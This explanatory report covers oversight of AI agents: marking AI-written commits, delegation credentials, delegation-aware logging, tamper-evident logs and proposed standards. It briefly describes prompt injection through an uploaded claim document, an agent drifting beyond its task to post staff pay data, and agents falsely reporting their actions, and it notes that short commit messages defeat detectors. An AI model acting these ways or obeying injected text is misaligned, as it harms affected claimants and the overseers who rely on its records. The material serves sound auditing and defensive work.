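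Counts of marked work depend heavily on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to late 2025 by combining two methods, but a search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 (3.3%). OpenAI's Codex appeared in 814,522 pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) but left only 843 traces in commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to squash merging, which combines all the commits in a proposal into one and can lose their markers. They labelled 495 results by hand to estimate false positives. Matches on an agent's own account were all correct, while matches on a tag in the author's name were correct 79% of the time in one snapshot and 87% in a later one.

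Nobody knows how much AI work goes unmarked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that some uses, such as accepting a suggestion while typing, leave no marker at all. Two figures give partial clues:

- Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study of 6,618 pull requests that a dataset had labelled as human. It found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of them. This only catches cases where some trace remained, so the true error rate is probably higher.
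- Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for Claude in 21,078 projects, but 36.4% of those projects had no marked Claude commits in the same period. Some may have set up the agent without using it, while others may have used it and left no marker.

### How well detectors recover missing markers

Horikawa and colleagues removed the markers from known agent commits and trained detectors to distinguish those commits from ones with no sign of AI. Given one commit of each kind, the best detector rated the agent's commit as more likely to be AI-written about 86% of the time.

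Agents' commits are rare in the sample, with about 590 marked as an agent's in a typical 10,000. At the setting the researchers chose, the detector would flag about 880 of those 10,000 commits, of which roughly 290 would be agents' and 590 people's. It would miss the other 300 agent commits. Two out of three flags would therefore be wrong, although some of the supposedly human commits may be unmarked AI work.

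The detectors relied mostly on long messages and large changes. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people working on the same projects. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, one detector's success at ranking Claude Code's commits fell from 79% to 54%, barely better than chance. A developer could probably avoid detection just by asking the agent for shorter messages.

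Detectors can also miss new agents. One trained without examples from Claude Code found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the setting chosen for the other agents. GPT-6 Sol, a general model with no special training for the task, did about as well as the specialised detectors on a sample of 4,000 commits, but it had the same problem with false alarms. Detectors can help a maintainer decide what to read first, but they cannot make up for a missing marker.

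### Whether markers are worth keeping

Reviewers have the most immediate use for a marker. A maintainer with a long queue may want to read a patch that an agent produced in one attempt more carefully than one where a model only corrected the English. But extra scrutiny also gives contributors a reason to stay silent, much as California's agencies could avoid a meeting by reporting no systems. A plain "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't separate the two patches either. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who develops a tool for handling kernel patches, found it easy to teach an agent to add more detail, as in this trailer from his own project:

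> Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]

The licensing argument is weaker than its supporters suggest. The US Copyright Office says that people can claim copyright only in their own contributions to a work made partly with AI, and that they should identify the AI-generated parts when they apply to register the work. The LPAR post argues that the kernel's licence, the GPL, relies on copyright and will be unenforceable if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel are AI-generated. But the post concedes that courts have not settled the law, and the kernel contains decades of code written before these tools existed. A trailer on a whole commit also would not show which lines a person wrote, which would require something like Agent Trace.

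The case for tracing faults has better evidence. Khosravani and Mockus used markers to compare how often projects reverted, or undid, different agents' commits. Projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, another agent, the figures were 1.38% for the agent and 1.03% for people. The agents may have had easier or harder tasks than the people, so these figures don't show which code was better. But if every commit were marked only "LLM", nobody could make this comparison, and a project couldn't find everything written by a particular model version that turned out to make a dangerous mistake.

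Collecting markers achieves little if nobody consults them. In September 2026, Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release of the kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the "Assisted-by" trailers could have helped show whether it was, but nobody had checked them.

Supporters of dropping the trailer can rightly argue that the sign-off is enough for accountability, because it names a responsible person who cannot blame the model, however much of the patch AI wrote. A project that could keep only one of the two lines should keep the sign-off. But the sign-off does not help anyone find related faults, because the person who signed may have used several models and forgotten which one wrote what.

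A yes-or-no marker also becomes less useful as AI writes more of the code. Someone looking for a fault in AI-written code can ignore 95% of the history if 5% of commits carry the marker, but only 5% of it if 95% do. Tom's Hardware reports that Torvalds said AI fixes drove most of the progress in the latest kernel, so some projects may soon reach that point. Details that differ between commits, such as the model version, the agent's task and whether a person read the result, would still be worth recording. Brauner suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own rule, which would let maintainers who use these details keep asking for them. The tools would have to record the model version automatically at commit time, since detectors cannot reliably recover it later, but only the developer can say whether anyone read the code.

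## How an agent carries proof of its authority

When a coding agent commits under a programmer's name, Git cannot show which of the two made the change. The same problem arises whenever an agent uses a person's login. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office gives case agent 1.4 her password. The claims system will record her as opening every file the agent opens. It will also let the agent approve payments because she is allowed to, even though the office's delegation record forbids the agent from doing so.

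Services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body. Keys shared by several programs cause a similar problem. Anyone who holds such a key can use it, so a service cannot tell the intended agent from one that an attacker controls (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*).

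Agents that click and type in a web browser are even harder to identify, because they use pages built for people. One proposal, Web Bot Auth, would have agents sign their web requests. According to South, this would show a website which company's platform the agent runs on, but not whose account the agent may use or for what purpose. To show that, the agent needs its own identity and a credential that names both the agent and the person it acts for.

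### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a widely used framework that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. An extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), lets a program swap one token for another and distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. In impersonation, only the user is visible to the service, while in delegation the agent keeps its own identity and both are visible.

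The benefits office's delegation record does not allow the case agent to use sub-agents. Suppose that in November 2026 the head of claims signs a new version that allows one, a letter agent that asks claimants for missing evidence. The exchange would then work like this:

1. The caseworker signs in. The office's authorisation server, the program that issues its tokens, creates a token that identifies her. An optional field, "may_act", can name the case agent as permitted to act for her.
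2. The case agent sends the server her token together with its own. It can also name the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens against the office's policy and issues a new one, with the caseworker as the subject and the case agent as the actor.
4. The case agent passes this token to the letter agent, which exchanges it for one that the letter service accepts. The server makes the letter agent the current actor and keeps the case agent as an earlier one.
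5. The letter service checks the final token and sends the letter.

The main contents of the final token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.benefits.example",
  "aud": "https://letters.benefits.example",
  "sub": "caseworker-0412",
  "scope": "letters.send",
  "nbf": 1794823200,
  "exp": 1794823500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "letter-agent-0.9",
    "act": {
      "sub": "case-agent-1.4"
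    }
  }
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The top-level "sub" (subject) is the person the agents act for. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, and they make the token valid from 10:00 to 10:05 UTC on 16 November 2026.

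Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". A service must base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The nested names of earlier actors therefore help only in later investigations. If the office suspended the case agent at 10:01, for example, the letter service could not refuse the letter on that ground. The authorisation server would have had to refuse the exchange, which had already taken place by then.

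The inner fields also contain only identities, so an investigator could see that the case agent came before the letter agent, but not whether it had permission to read files as well as send letters. The standard does not require each new token to be narrower than the last and leaves that to the server's policy.

The standard also permits impersonation. If an agent submits the caseworker's token without its own, the server can issue a token that names only her, and the office again can't tell from the token whether she or the agent acted. An office that wants a record of its agents should set the server to refuse such requests.

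### Authority that can only shrink

Another kind of credential, the macaroon, lets each holder add restrictions, called caveats, but not remove any, so no holder can widen a permission while passing it on. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Macaroons* as a more flexible version of the cookies that websites use to recognise a browser.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work out the key from the code. The service that issues the macaroon has a secret key, K, and starts a chain:

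T₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

T₁ = HMAC(T₀, caveat 1)

Tₙ = HMAC(Tₙ₋₁, caveat n)

Each code becomes the key for the next. The macaroon consists of the identifier, the caveats and only the last code.

Suppose the claims service gives the case agent a macaroon that has the caveat "claim = 88213" and ends in T₁. To let the letter agent send a letter about this claim but not read the file, the case agent adds the caveat "action = send letter" and calculates T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "action = send letter"). The letter agent receives the identifier, both caveats and T₂.

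When the letter agent presents the macaroon, the service recalculates the chain from K and compares the result with T₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats. If the letter agent deletes the second caveat to read the file, the service's calculation ends at T₁, which does not match T₂. The letter agent cannot supply T₁ because it would have to run HMAC backwards.

Adding a looser caveat does not expand the agent's authority either, because a request must satisfy every caveat. For example, in the implementation that Madden (2024) describes, the earliest expiry time applies.

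The mathematics guarantees only that the letter agent gets no more access than the case agent had. If the first macaroon covered every claim and the case agent didn't restrict it, the letter agent could access every claim too. Some newer systems use AI to choose the restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one that selects permissions by how well their meaning matches the task, then passes them on in macaroons. A poor match would produce a permission that is securely protected but unsuited to the task.

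As a record, a macaroon preserves every restriction in order, but it doesn't show who added each one unless a caveat includes that information. An exchanged token can preserve the names but not the earlier restrictions. To check an old macaroon that uses HMAC, an auditor needs the secret key K, and anyone who has K could have forged the macaroon.

Token exchange and macaroons also suit different settings. South notes that token exchange keeps control in one place but adds a delay, since an agent has to contact the server for each new token. A macaroon's holder can restrict it without contacting anyone, which is faster but makes the permission harder to withdraw later.

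### Limits that a delegation can carry

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) distinguishes six types of delegation to agents. The broadest, full delegation, lets an agent do everything the delegator may do, much like lending it a password. The other five impose limits, such as a limit on the number of uses, which South recommends.

| Limit | Example at the benefits office | What a system needs in order to check it |
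|---|---|---|
| Scope | Send evidence letters, but not read files | The requested action |
| Condition | Only while the claim is open | The claim's current status |
| Depth | The case agent may use one sub-agent, which may not use another | The chain of actors |
| Time | From 10:00 to 10:05 | A clock |
| Several approvers | Two of three managers must approve a mass mailing | Each manager's approval |
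| Number of uses | One letter per claim | A count that every copy of the agent shares |

A service can check scope and time from the token alone, but most of the other limits depend on facts that change after the authorisation server issues it. For example, a claimant might withdraw the claim at 10:02 while the token remains valid until 10:05. That server also has to enforce the depth limit when it issues each token, because the token exchange standard doesn't allow the letter service to base its decision on earlier actors.

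Ibrahim and Li would keep delegations in a live graph instead of fixed tokens. Before an agent opens a folder, the system checks that an unbroken chain of delegations links the agent to a person who may open it, and that the agent has an active session covering that folder. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. When the hour ends or someone removes the session, the agent loses access without anyone finding and cancelling a token. But the design assumes a central system that all the agents can reach, which is easier to arrange within one organisation than across several.

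### Tying the credential to an organisation's record

A valid token shows that a server issued it, but the server may have used an outdated list of permissions. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called the Authority Protocol, which checks each payment against the organisation's own record of who may do what. The paper reports no tests of the design, and all five authors are executives of ChainIT, a company that has its own identity and payment products.

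The protocol starts with a versioned record of authority in the organisation, similar to a delegation register. When a person with authority delegates some of it to an agent, a second record lists:

- the person, the agent and the version of the organisation's record that permits the delegation
- the permitted purpose, trading partners and types of transaction
- the limits on each payment and on the total
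- the period of validity and the conditions for revocation
- whether the agent may delegate further, and when a human must approve.

Each change creates a new linked entry and leaves the existing record unedited, so readers can find out what the agent was allowed to do on a past date, as with the versioned register entries that Das and colleagues recommend. The record alone does not give the agent access. Before each payment, the system checks that the delegation is still in force, then issues a single-use credential for that payment.

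In the paper's example, finance director Jane may approve payments to suppliers of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She lets an agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, but doesn't let it delegate that authority. The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice by itself. Later, when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains, it submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment. The system reserves the money for one payment before checking the other, so it refuses the second. If it checked each payment separately against the balance, it could let both through.

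The agent also prepares a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. Jane and a second person must approve it, and the system ties their approvals to a hash of the payment details, including the amount and the supplier's account number. If someone changes the account number, the hash changes and the approvals are no longer valid. The approvals apply only to this payment and don't change the agent's usual limits.

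Letting the agent act alone below set limits also reduces the number of requests that people have to approve. South warns that users who face too many requests will start to approve them by reflex.

Of the credentials and records discussed here, the Authority Protocol's comes closest to a full delegation record. Its "purpose" covers what the agent may do, such as paying cloud suppliers, but not why the company chose an agent over a clerk or a simpler program. Blackburn and colleagues also acknowledge that the protocol cannot stop a properly authorised person from approving a fraudulent invoice, or people with the right permissions from colluding.

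Google's Agent Payments Protocol instead starts from the buyer's instruction and uses signed digital documents called mandates. Suppose a manager tells an agent to buy a scanner for less than £300 by Friday. An "intent mandate" records this instruction. When the agent finds a suitable scanner, the manager approves the purchase by signing a "cart mandate" for that item. If she authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate for her, provided the purchase exactly meets her conditions.

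The intent mandate records what the buyer asked for, which an ordinary token does not. But when the agent completes the purchase alone, the intent mandate is the only evidence of the buyer's wishes. If she had asked only for "a good scanner", her signature would not help settle a dispute about an £800 one.

### Support in 2026

Agents have access to far more tools than a few years ago. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public projects using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. MCP originally had no way to check who was connecting. It now uses OAuth, but MCP's rules cover only the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server. In October 2025, South found that developers often wrote their own solutions for the connection from the server to a service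 such as GitHub, so the record of who delegated to whom can break there.

The large cloud companies offer partial solutions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers restrict which tools or services an agent can use. According to Surapani and colleagues, however, the service that the agent calls receives the agent's identity but not what a person delegated to it. Microsoft and Okta also sell systems for managing agents' identities, but South found that such products did not work well together. No popular protocol supported an agent that works for a team whose members have different permissions. The benefits office could have this problem if several caseworkers shared one case agent.

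Token exchange has been on the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, since January 2020. Two proposals from 2026 address gaps in it:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe actors across several kinds of token. The existing standards have no agreed way to show whether an actor is, for example, a person or an AI agent.
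- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and checking the whole chain. They offer six versions, partly because an organisation may not want every recipient to see all the actors.

Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF. McGuinness's April draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. Companies can experiment with them, but other companies' systems may not support them.

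The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on some of the underlying parts. South draws on its advice that one program should decide whether to allow an action and another should enforce the decision. Blackburn and colleagues apply its July 2025 guidelines on how strongly to verify a person's identity to people approving payments. Both documents are about access in general, so neither covers how to record a chain of agents.

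Macaroons have had even less support. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a blog post from the cloud company Fly.io, describes them as "more talked about than implemented", and Madden's 2024 slides list the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them. Exchanged tokens are therefore more practical for most offices, even though macaroons give a stronger guarantee.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards. They also found that no type of credential is enough by itself.

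### What to keep after a token expires

A token lists what an agent may do but rarely includes the purpose. The scope "letters.send" would be the same whether the letter agent was asking for a missing payslip or telling a claimant to repay money. A macaroon can include a caveat about purpose, but the letter service can enforce that caveat only if it can recognise the purpose from the request. The service could check for an approved template number, for example, but could not easily tell whether a letter was necessary.

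Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can also remain valid after the agent has finished its task, or expire halfway through. Services have no use for a token once it has expired, and nobody may have kept a copy. In 2028, an investigator at the benefits office might find a log of the letter but no record of the permission behind it.

The office could add a field to each token with the number of the case agent's entry in its register, such as "BO-0018, version 2". With this shared identifier, which most of today's records lack, the investigator could go from the token to the reason for the delegation, its end date and the person who signed it. The office would still need to archive the token's contents, because the register entry does not show which caseworker the agent was acting for that morning. It should not archive working credentials, since anyone who broke into the archive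 could use them. Blackburn and colleagues propose keeping an identifier or hash of each credential instead, along with details such as when it expired and who approved the payment.

W3C's provenance standard, which calls its delegation link "actedOnBehalfOf", offers a common format for the chain itself. The token shown earlier would become two statements, each naming the delegate first:

```
actedOnBehalfOf(letter-agent-0.9, case-agent-1.4, send-letter-88213)
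actedOnBehalfOf(case-agent-1.4, caseworker-0412, send-letter-88213)
```

The office could add a third statement from its own files to connect the caseworker to the head of claims. A token that begins with whoever signed in cannot record that link. People and agents would then appear in one chain, and the statements would stay readable after the office replaced its login system. However, the office would have to add the scope and expiry itself, and anyone can write such a statement, whereas only the authorisation server can sign a token. An investigator could check that the chain is genuine if an archive kept each statement with the signed contents behind it, stored so that nobody could reuse them as a credential.

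## Reconstructing what an agent did under a delegation

An archive of tokens shows what the benefits office allowed its agents to do, but an investigator also needs to know what they did. Suppose that on 16 November 2026 the case agent is preparing claims, at a caseworker's request, for two partners who share a bank account. Only one partner has agreed to let the office check that account. At 10:04 the event log shows the agent opening a statement from it. Whether the agent stayed within its limits depends on which claim it was working on, and ordinary logs have no field for the claim.

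### Two explanations for one log

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) shows that ordinary logs and traces are not, in general, enough to determine which actions belonged to which delegation. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software and could profit from demand for better logs, but their argument is a short proof that anyone can check.

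In one example, an agent works under two delegations at once, here called X and Y. The agent uses Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for shared pages. The software has linked the agent's six actions into two traces.

| Event | Trace | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a file in Drive | A | X | X |
| 2. Read a message in Slack | B | Y | X |
| 3. Read another file in Drive | A | X | Y |
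| 4. Read a page in Confluence | B | Y | Y |
| 5. Post a message in Slack | B | Y | X |
| 6. Write a file in Drive | A | X | Y |

Assignment 1 follows the traces. In assignment 2, the agent read a file and a message under X and then posted an update, while under Y it read a file and a page and then wrote a document. Both are plausible, and the log would be the same in either case. (The paper's own second assignment groups events by tool, but as printed it is identical to the first, because every event in trace A took place in Drive. The table uses a different one.)

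Traces link events by cause rather than by authority, so they are not enough to establish which delegation an action fell under. An agent that searches two systems in parallel, or retries after an error, can leave several unconnected traces under one delegation. One trace can also cover two delegations, for instance when an agent passes part of its task to a sub-agent with narrower permissions.

To state the general result, let E be the logged events, R_causal the causal links between them, and attr their attributes, such as time, user and tool. Let R_auth be the relation that matches each event to its delegation. The proposition is that if the attributes do not encode the delegation, at least two different versions of R_auth fit the same log. The proof has four steps:

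1. Take any log with at least two events, and two delegations, X and Y.
2. Choose a group of events, S, that is neither empty nor the whole log. Assign S to X and everything else to Y.
3. Choose a different group, S′, and do the same.
4. The two assignments differ, but E, R_causal and attr are the same under both. Nobody can therefore work out from the log alone which assignment is correct.

With six events and two delegations, 2⁶ − 2 = 62 assignments fit the log, if each delegation covers at least one event.

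The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the log leaves out the delegation. How much it matters in practice depends on how often logs do leave it out and how often delegations overlap. An office that gives each agent one task at a time would have little trouble. The proof also counts far-fetched assignments that an investigator would dismiss, so although it rules out certainty, an investigator could still make a good guess.

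### Attaching the delegation to each action

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation at the moment of action. Their design routes agents' requests to tools through a gateway, a program that logs each request in a common format. The format has four important features:

- **Delegation identifier.** The gateway issues it and ties it to an authenticated user. If agents could supply their own, a compromised agent could log its actions under somebody else's delegation.
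- **Parent link.** When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the new delegation points to the one it came from, so an investigator can search for a delegation together with all its descendants.
- **Common action names.** The gateway translates each tool's own terms into a small vocabulary, of which the core is "read", "write", "share" and "invoke". For example, "get", "download" and "readFile" all become "read".
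- **Explicit "unknown".** If a request arrives without a delegation, the gateway records that fact, so that nobody mistakes it for a gap in the log.

A session number would not be enough to reconstruct what an agent did under a delegation. Sub-agents often run in their own sessions, retries can start new ones, and the number does not show which delegation came from which.

The benefits office could not rely on its register number alone either, because every claim the case agent prepares falls under entry BO-0018. It would need a further identifier for each task. The log entry for a letter about claim 88213 might then include these fields:

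```
time:                  2026-11-16T10:03:20Z
event_id:              e-70412
delegation_id:         task-5521-letter
delegation_parent_id:  task-5521
principal.user_id:     caseworker-0412
agent.agent_id:        letter-agent-0.9
tool.name:             letters
action.semantic:       share
```

The parent of task-5521 would be version 2 of BO-0018. An investigator could search from task-5521 to see everything both agents did for this claim, or from BO-0018 to review the whole arrangement. This kind of identifier would also show which partner's claim the agent was preparing when it opened the bank statement.

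A log that links an agent's actions to a caseworker's task would not show why the agent took them. For example, a document that a claimant uploads might contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to send a letter to the wrong address. The log would correctly place that letter under the caseworker's task, although she never wanted it. The agent's own explanation might not help, because such explanations are unreliable.

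Someone could also try to hide a pattern by splitting the work across several delegations. Mishra and Sharad describe an insider who issues ten delegations to read one sensitive document each, and an eleventh to share the results. No single delegation looks alarming, but an investigator can still search for everything done in that person's name. Requests that bypass the gateway are harder to investigate because they leave no entry. If the office has a list of the tools its agents should use, a listed tool with no entries may be a warning sign.

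### Measuring drift

An agent can go beyond its original task without anyone changing its permissions. In Mishra and Sharad's example, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures and customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel.

To detect such changes, they define a delegation's envelope, which lists the kinds of action taken under it:

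Env(d) = the set of all (tool type, action, resource type, sensitivity) combinations under delegation d and its descendants

Drift occurs when the envelope grows in a way the organisation monitors, such as a first "share" or a more sensitive kind of file, and nobody has approved a wider delegation. A simple detector would record the envelope during an early period and flag serious additions after that.

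The benefits office could apply this to everything under version 2 of BO-0018:

| Period | Tool type | Action | Resource type | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | Claims system | Read | Claim file | Confidential |
| First two weeks | Claims system | Write | Claim file | Confidential |
| First two weeks | Letter service | Share | Evidence letter | Confidential |
| Week 6 | Tax records | Read | Tax return | Restricted |
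| Week 6 | Email | Share | Claim file | Confidential |

Both rows for week 6 are new, so the office would look for a decision that allowed them. If it found none, it would have to check whether the agent had exceeded its task or had met an unusual claim that required a tax return.

The envelope would miss some breaches of the delegation record. For example, the agent may send only one evidence letter per claim, but a second would have the same four values as the first. The basic action names are also too coarse for this office, because saving a draft and approving a claim could both count as writing to a claim file. The format allows extra names, so the office could add "approve". If the early period already includes improper actions, they would look normal. The office would do better to compare the envelope with its written limits as well as with past behaviour. Mishra and Sharad did not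 measure how often their detector raises false alarms.

### How well investigators could guess

The experiments tested how well an investigator could sort actions into delegations without the identifier. The large test simulated 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. It covered three kinds of work, with 3,000 runs of each, and between 60% and 80% of events carried a trace number.

The paper compares three ways of grouping events: by trace, by closeness in time, and by a combination of trace, session, timing, user, agent and tool. Recall is the share of a delegation's actions that a method put in the right group. Ambiguity is the number of groupings that remained possible, so 1 is ideal. The table gives median recall, then median ambiguity.

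| Simulated work | By trace | By time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from several tools in parallel | 0.06; 1 | 1; 169 | 1; 1,543 |
| Several agents working together | 1; 1 | 1; 10,856 | 1; 107,718 |
| Repeated attempts after errors | 0.04; 1 | 1; 130 | 1; 1,107 |

Grouping actions by trace usually gave one clear answer, but it missed about 95% of a typical delegation's actions for parallel reading and repeated attempts. Each delegation's actions were split across a median of 35 unconnected groups for parallel reading and 55 for repeated attempts. The method did well on the third kind of work, which involved several agents, only because the simulation happened to give each delegation a single connected trace.

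The other two methods found nearly everything but left many possible groupings. Grouping by time also had a weak tail: for one delegation in twenty, recall was 0.79 or lower with parallel reading and 0.68 or lower with repeated attempts. (The paper's text credits two of these figures to different methods than its table does. The figures here follow the table.)

High recall alone is weak evidence that a method groups actions well, because it can be achieved by putting too many actions in each group. An investigator who assigned a whole day's log to one claim would miss nothing, but most of the entries would be irrelevant. The study does not report precision, the share of grouped actions that belonged in their group.

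With the identifier, recall and ambiguity are both 1 by design, so these values are not experimental findings. They apply only to requests that passed through the gateway, which the simulation set to cover 80% of requests. The simulated conditions were chosen to stress the older methods, so the figures do not show how often real investigators would fail.

In a small deployment with real tool calls, 50 runs of each kind of work produced about 70,000 events. The new fields increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of requests. Searches took about as long as before but were much simpler to write, with 1 to 3 steps instead of 6 to 14. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to be higher in a large organisation.

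### Detecting changes to a log

Even a log with perfect identifiers is poor evidence if someone can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain makes edits detectable by giving each record a code that also depends on the record before it:

h₀ = a fixed starting value

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Unlike a macaroon's chain of caveats, this chain needs no secret key, so anyone with the records can check it.

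In the example below, someone changes record 2 to hide that the office asked for a bank statement. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:02, case agent opens claim 88213 | h₁ = 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. 10:03, letter agent asks for a bank statement (changed to "a payslip") | h₂ = 9c07 | 52be |
| 3. 10:06, case agent saves a draft | h₃ = e84d | 1b96 |

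Record 3 is untouched, but its code changes because it depends on h₂. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 1b96 instead of e84d and knows that somebody has altered the log.

This works only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of e84d. A person who controls the whole log could change record 2, recalculate both later codes and leave a chain that looks valid. Deleting record 3 would also leave a valid chain of two records. The office could guard against both by sending the latest code to an outside body every evening, although someone could still alter records made since the last code was sent.

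The chain also cannot show that the log is complete or true. If the letter agent sends a letter and nothing records it, the chain has no gap. If the agent reports asking for a payslip when it asked for a bank statement, the chain protects the false report as well as it would a true one.

### The Right to History system

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people should be entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Zhang, an independent researcher, built a system, PunkGo, to provide this record. Agents submit their actions to a trusted program, which checks them against the agent's permissions and adds them to a log. The program can also hold an action until a person approves it, and it records both the approval request and the person's answer.

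PunkGo uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple hash chain. The program hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Someone who holds a trusted root can confirm that a record is in the log with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For 10,000 records, that takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. With a hash chain, checking an early record against the latest hash means recalculating every later step. Websites' security certificates already rely on public logs that use Merkle trees.

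In one test, Zhang submitted five actions and then changed the third directly in the database, and the proof for that action failed. In another, PunkGo recorded all 15 permitted actions and rejected five others that were outside the agent's limits. It handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. But creating a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 records, and a test with 100,000 was impractical because the program reloads the whole tree each time.

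PunkGo does not log the attempts it rejects, so an investigator would not learn that an agent had tried five times to change a forbidden file. Zhang says users could add logging of rejected attempts as an option. Agents run commands themselves and then report the results, and PunkGo checks the format of each report but not whether it is true. PunkGo also does not protect against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. Comparing the tree's roots with copies held elsewhere would reveal this, but PunkGo does not yet publish the roots externally.

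A log that nobody can alter may also conflict with people's right to have their data erased. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when the data must be erased. The hashes would still match the encrypted text, so the rest of the log would remain verifiable. PunkGo does not yet do this.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply. Three articles of the 2024 text matter most:

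| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act requires the logs to include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

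For other systems, Article 12 does not require the log to record the delegation behind each action, so a provider could probably comply with a log that mixes up the two partners' claims. The six-month minimum is also short for a benefits dispute, although the Act requires a period that suits the system's purpose, and other laws may require a longer one. An office that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the log of the payment held in September 2026 long before the claimant complained in 2028.

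Zhang points out that the logging rules in Article 12 fit poorly when people run agents on their own machines. The rules are written as though there is a central provider, but a person running their own agent may be provider, deployer and overseer at once.

### Proposed internet standards

An organisation can choose its own log format, but an agent's work often involves several organisations. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

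Their draft proposes four kinds of record, linked by shared identifiers:

- Interaction records contain requests, answers and approvals.
- Action records describe what happened at the tool or service.
- Delegation records list who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- Authorisation transition records show when permissions began, changed or ended.

Each party records its own part, so the airline's record of the booking can contradict a false report by the booking agency's agent. PunkGo's single log could not do this. A separate auditing service would sign the records and register the important ones in an external tamper-evident log. To protect privacy, that log could hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere. The draft does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what it did, or of all the parties colluding.

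In the sample delegation record, agent-42 lets a sub-agent send email until 10:30. The record has no field for the reason, although its links lead back towards the user's request. The sample action record from the same work lists only permission to write to a calendar. Both records are illustrations, but an auditor who found such a pair in real logs would want to know where agent-42 got the authority to send email.

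Mishra and Sharad's log format puts a delegation identifier on every action. The draft's sample action record instead lists who acted for whom and links to the request behind the action. If a user had given the same agent two tasks, an auditor using the draft's records would have to follow those links to tell which task each action belonged to, and one missing record could make that impossible.

Neither is an internet standard. The draft's current version, dated 7 September 2026, is still an individual draft and will expire on 11 March 2027 unless renewed. In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, for a session to set up a working group on the subject, with support from Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to its public history, which doesn't include a reason.

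One possible objection is that other groups already cover much of the work. Thomas Fossati wrote in May that he saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, including the one for OAuth, in a message quoted in IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. That was one participant's comment, not an official explanation. A general lack of interest in agents seems unlikely, since three of the five sessions on possible new work that the IETF scheduled for its July meeting concerned agents.

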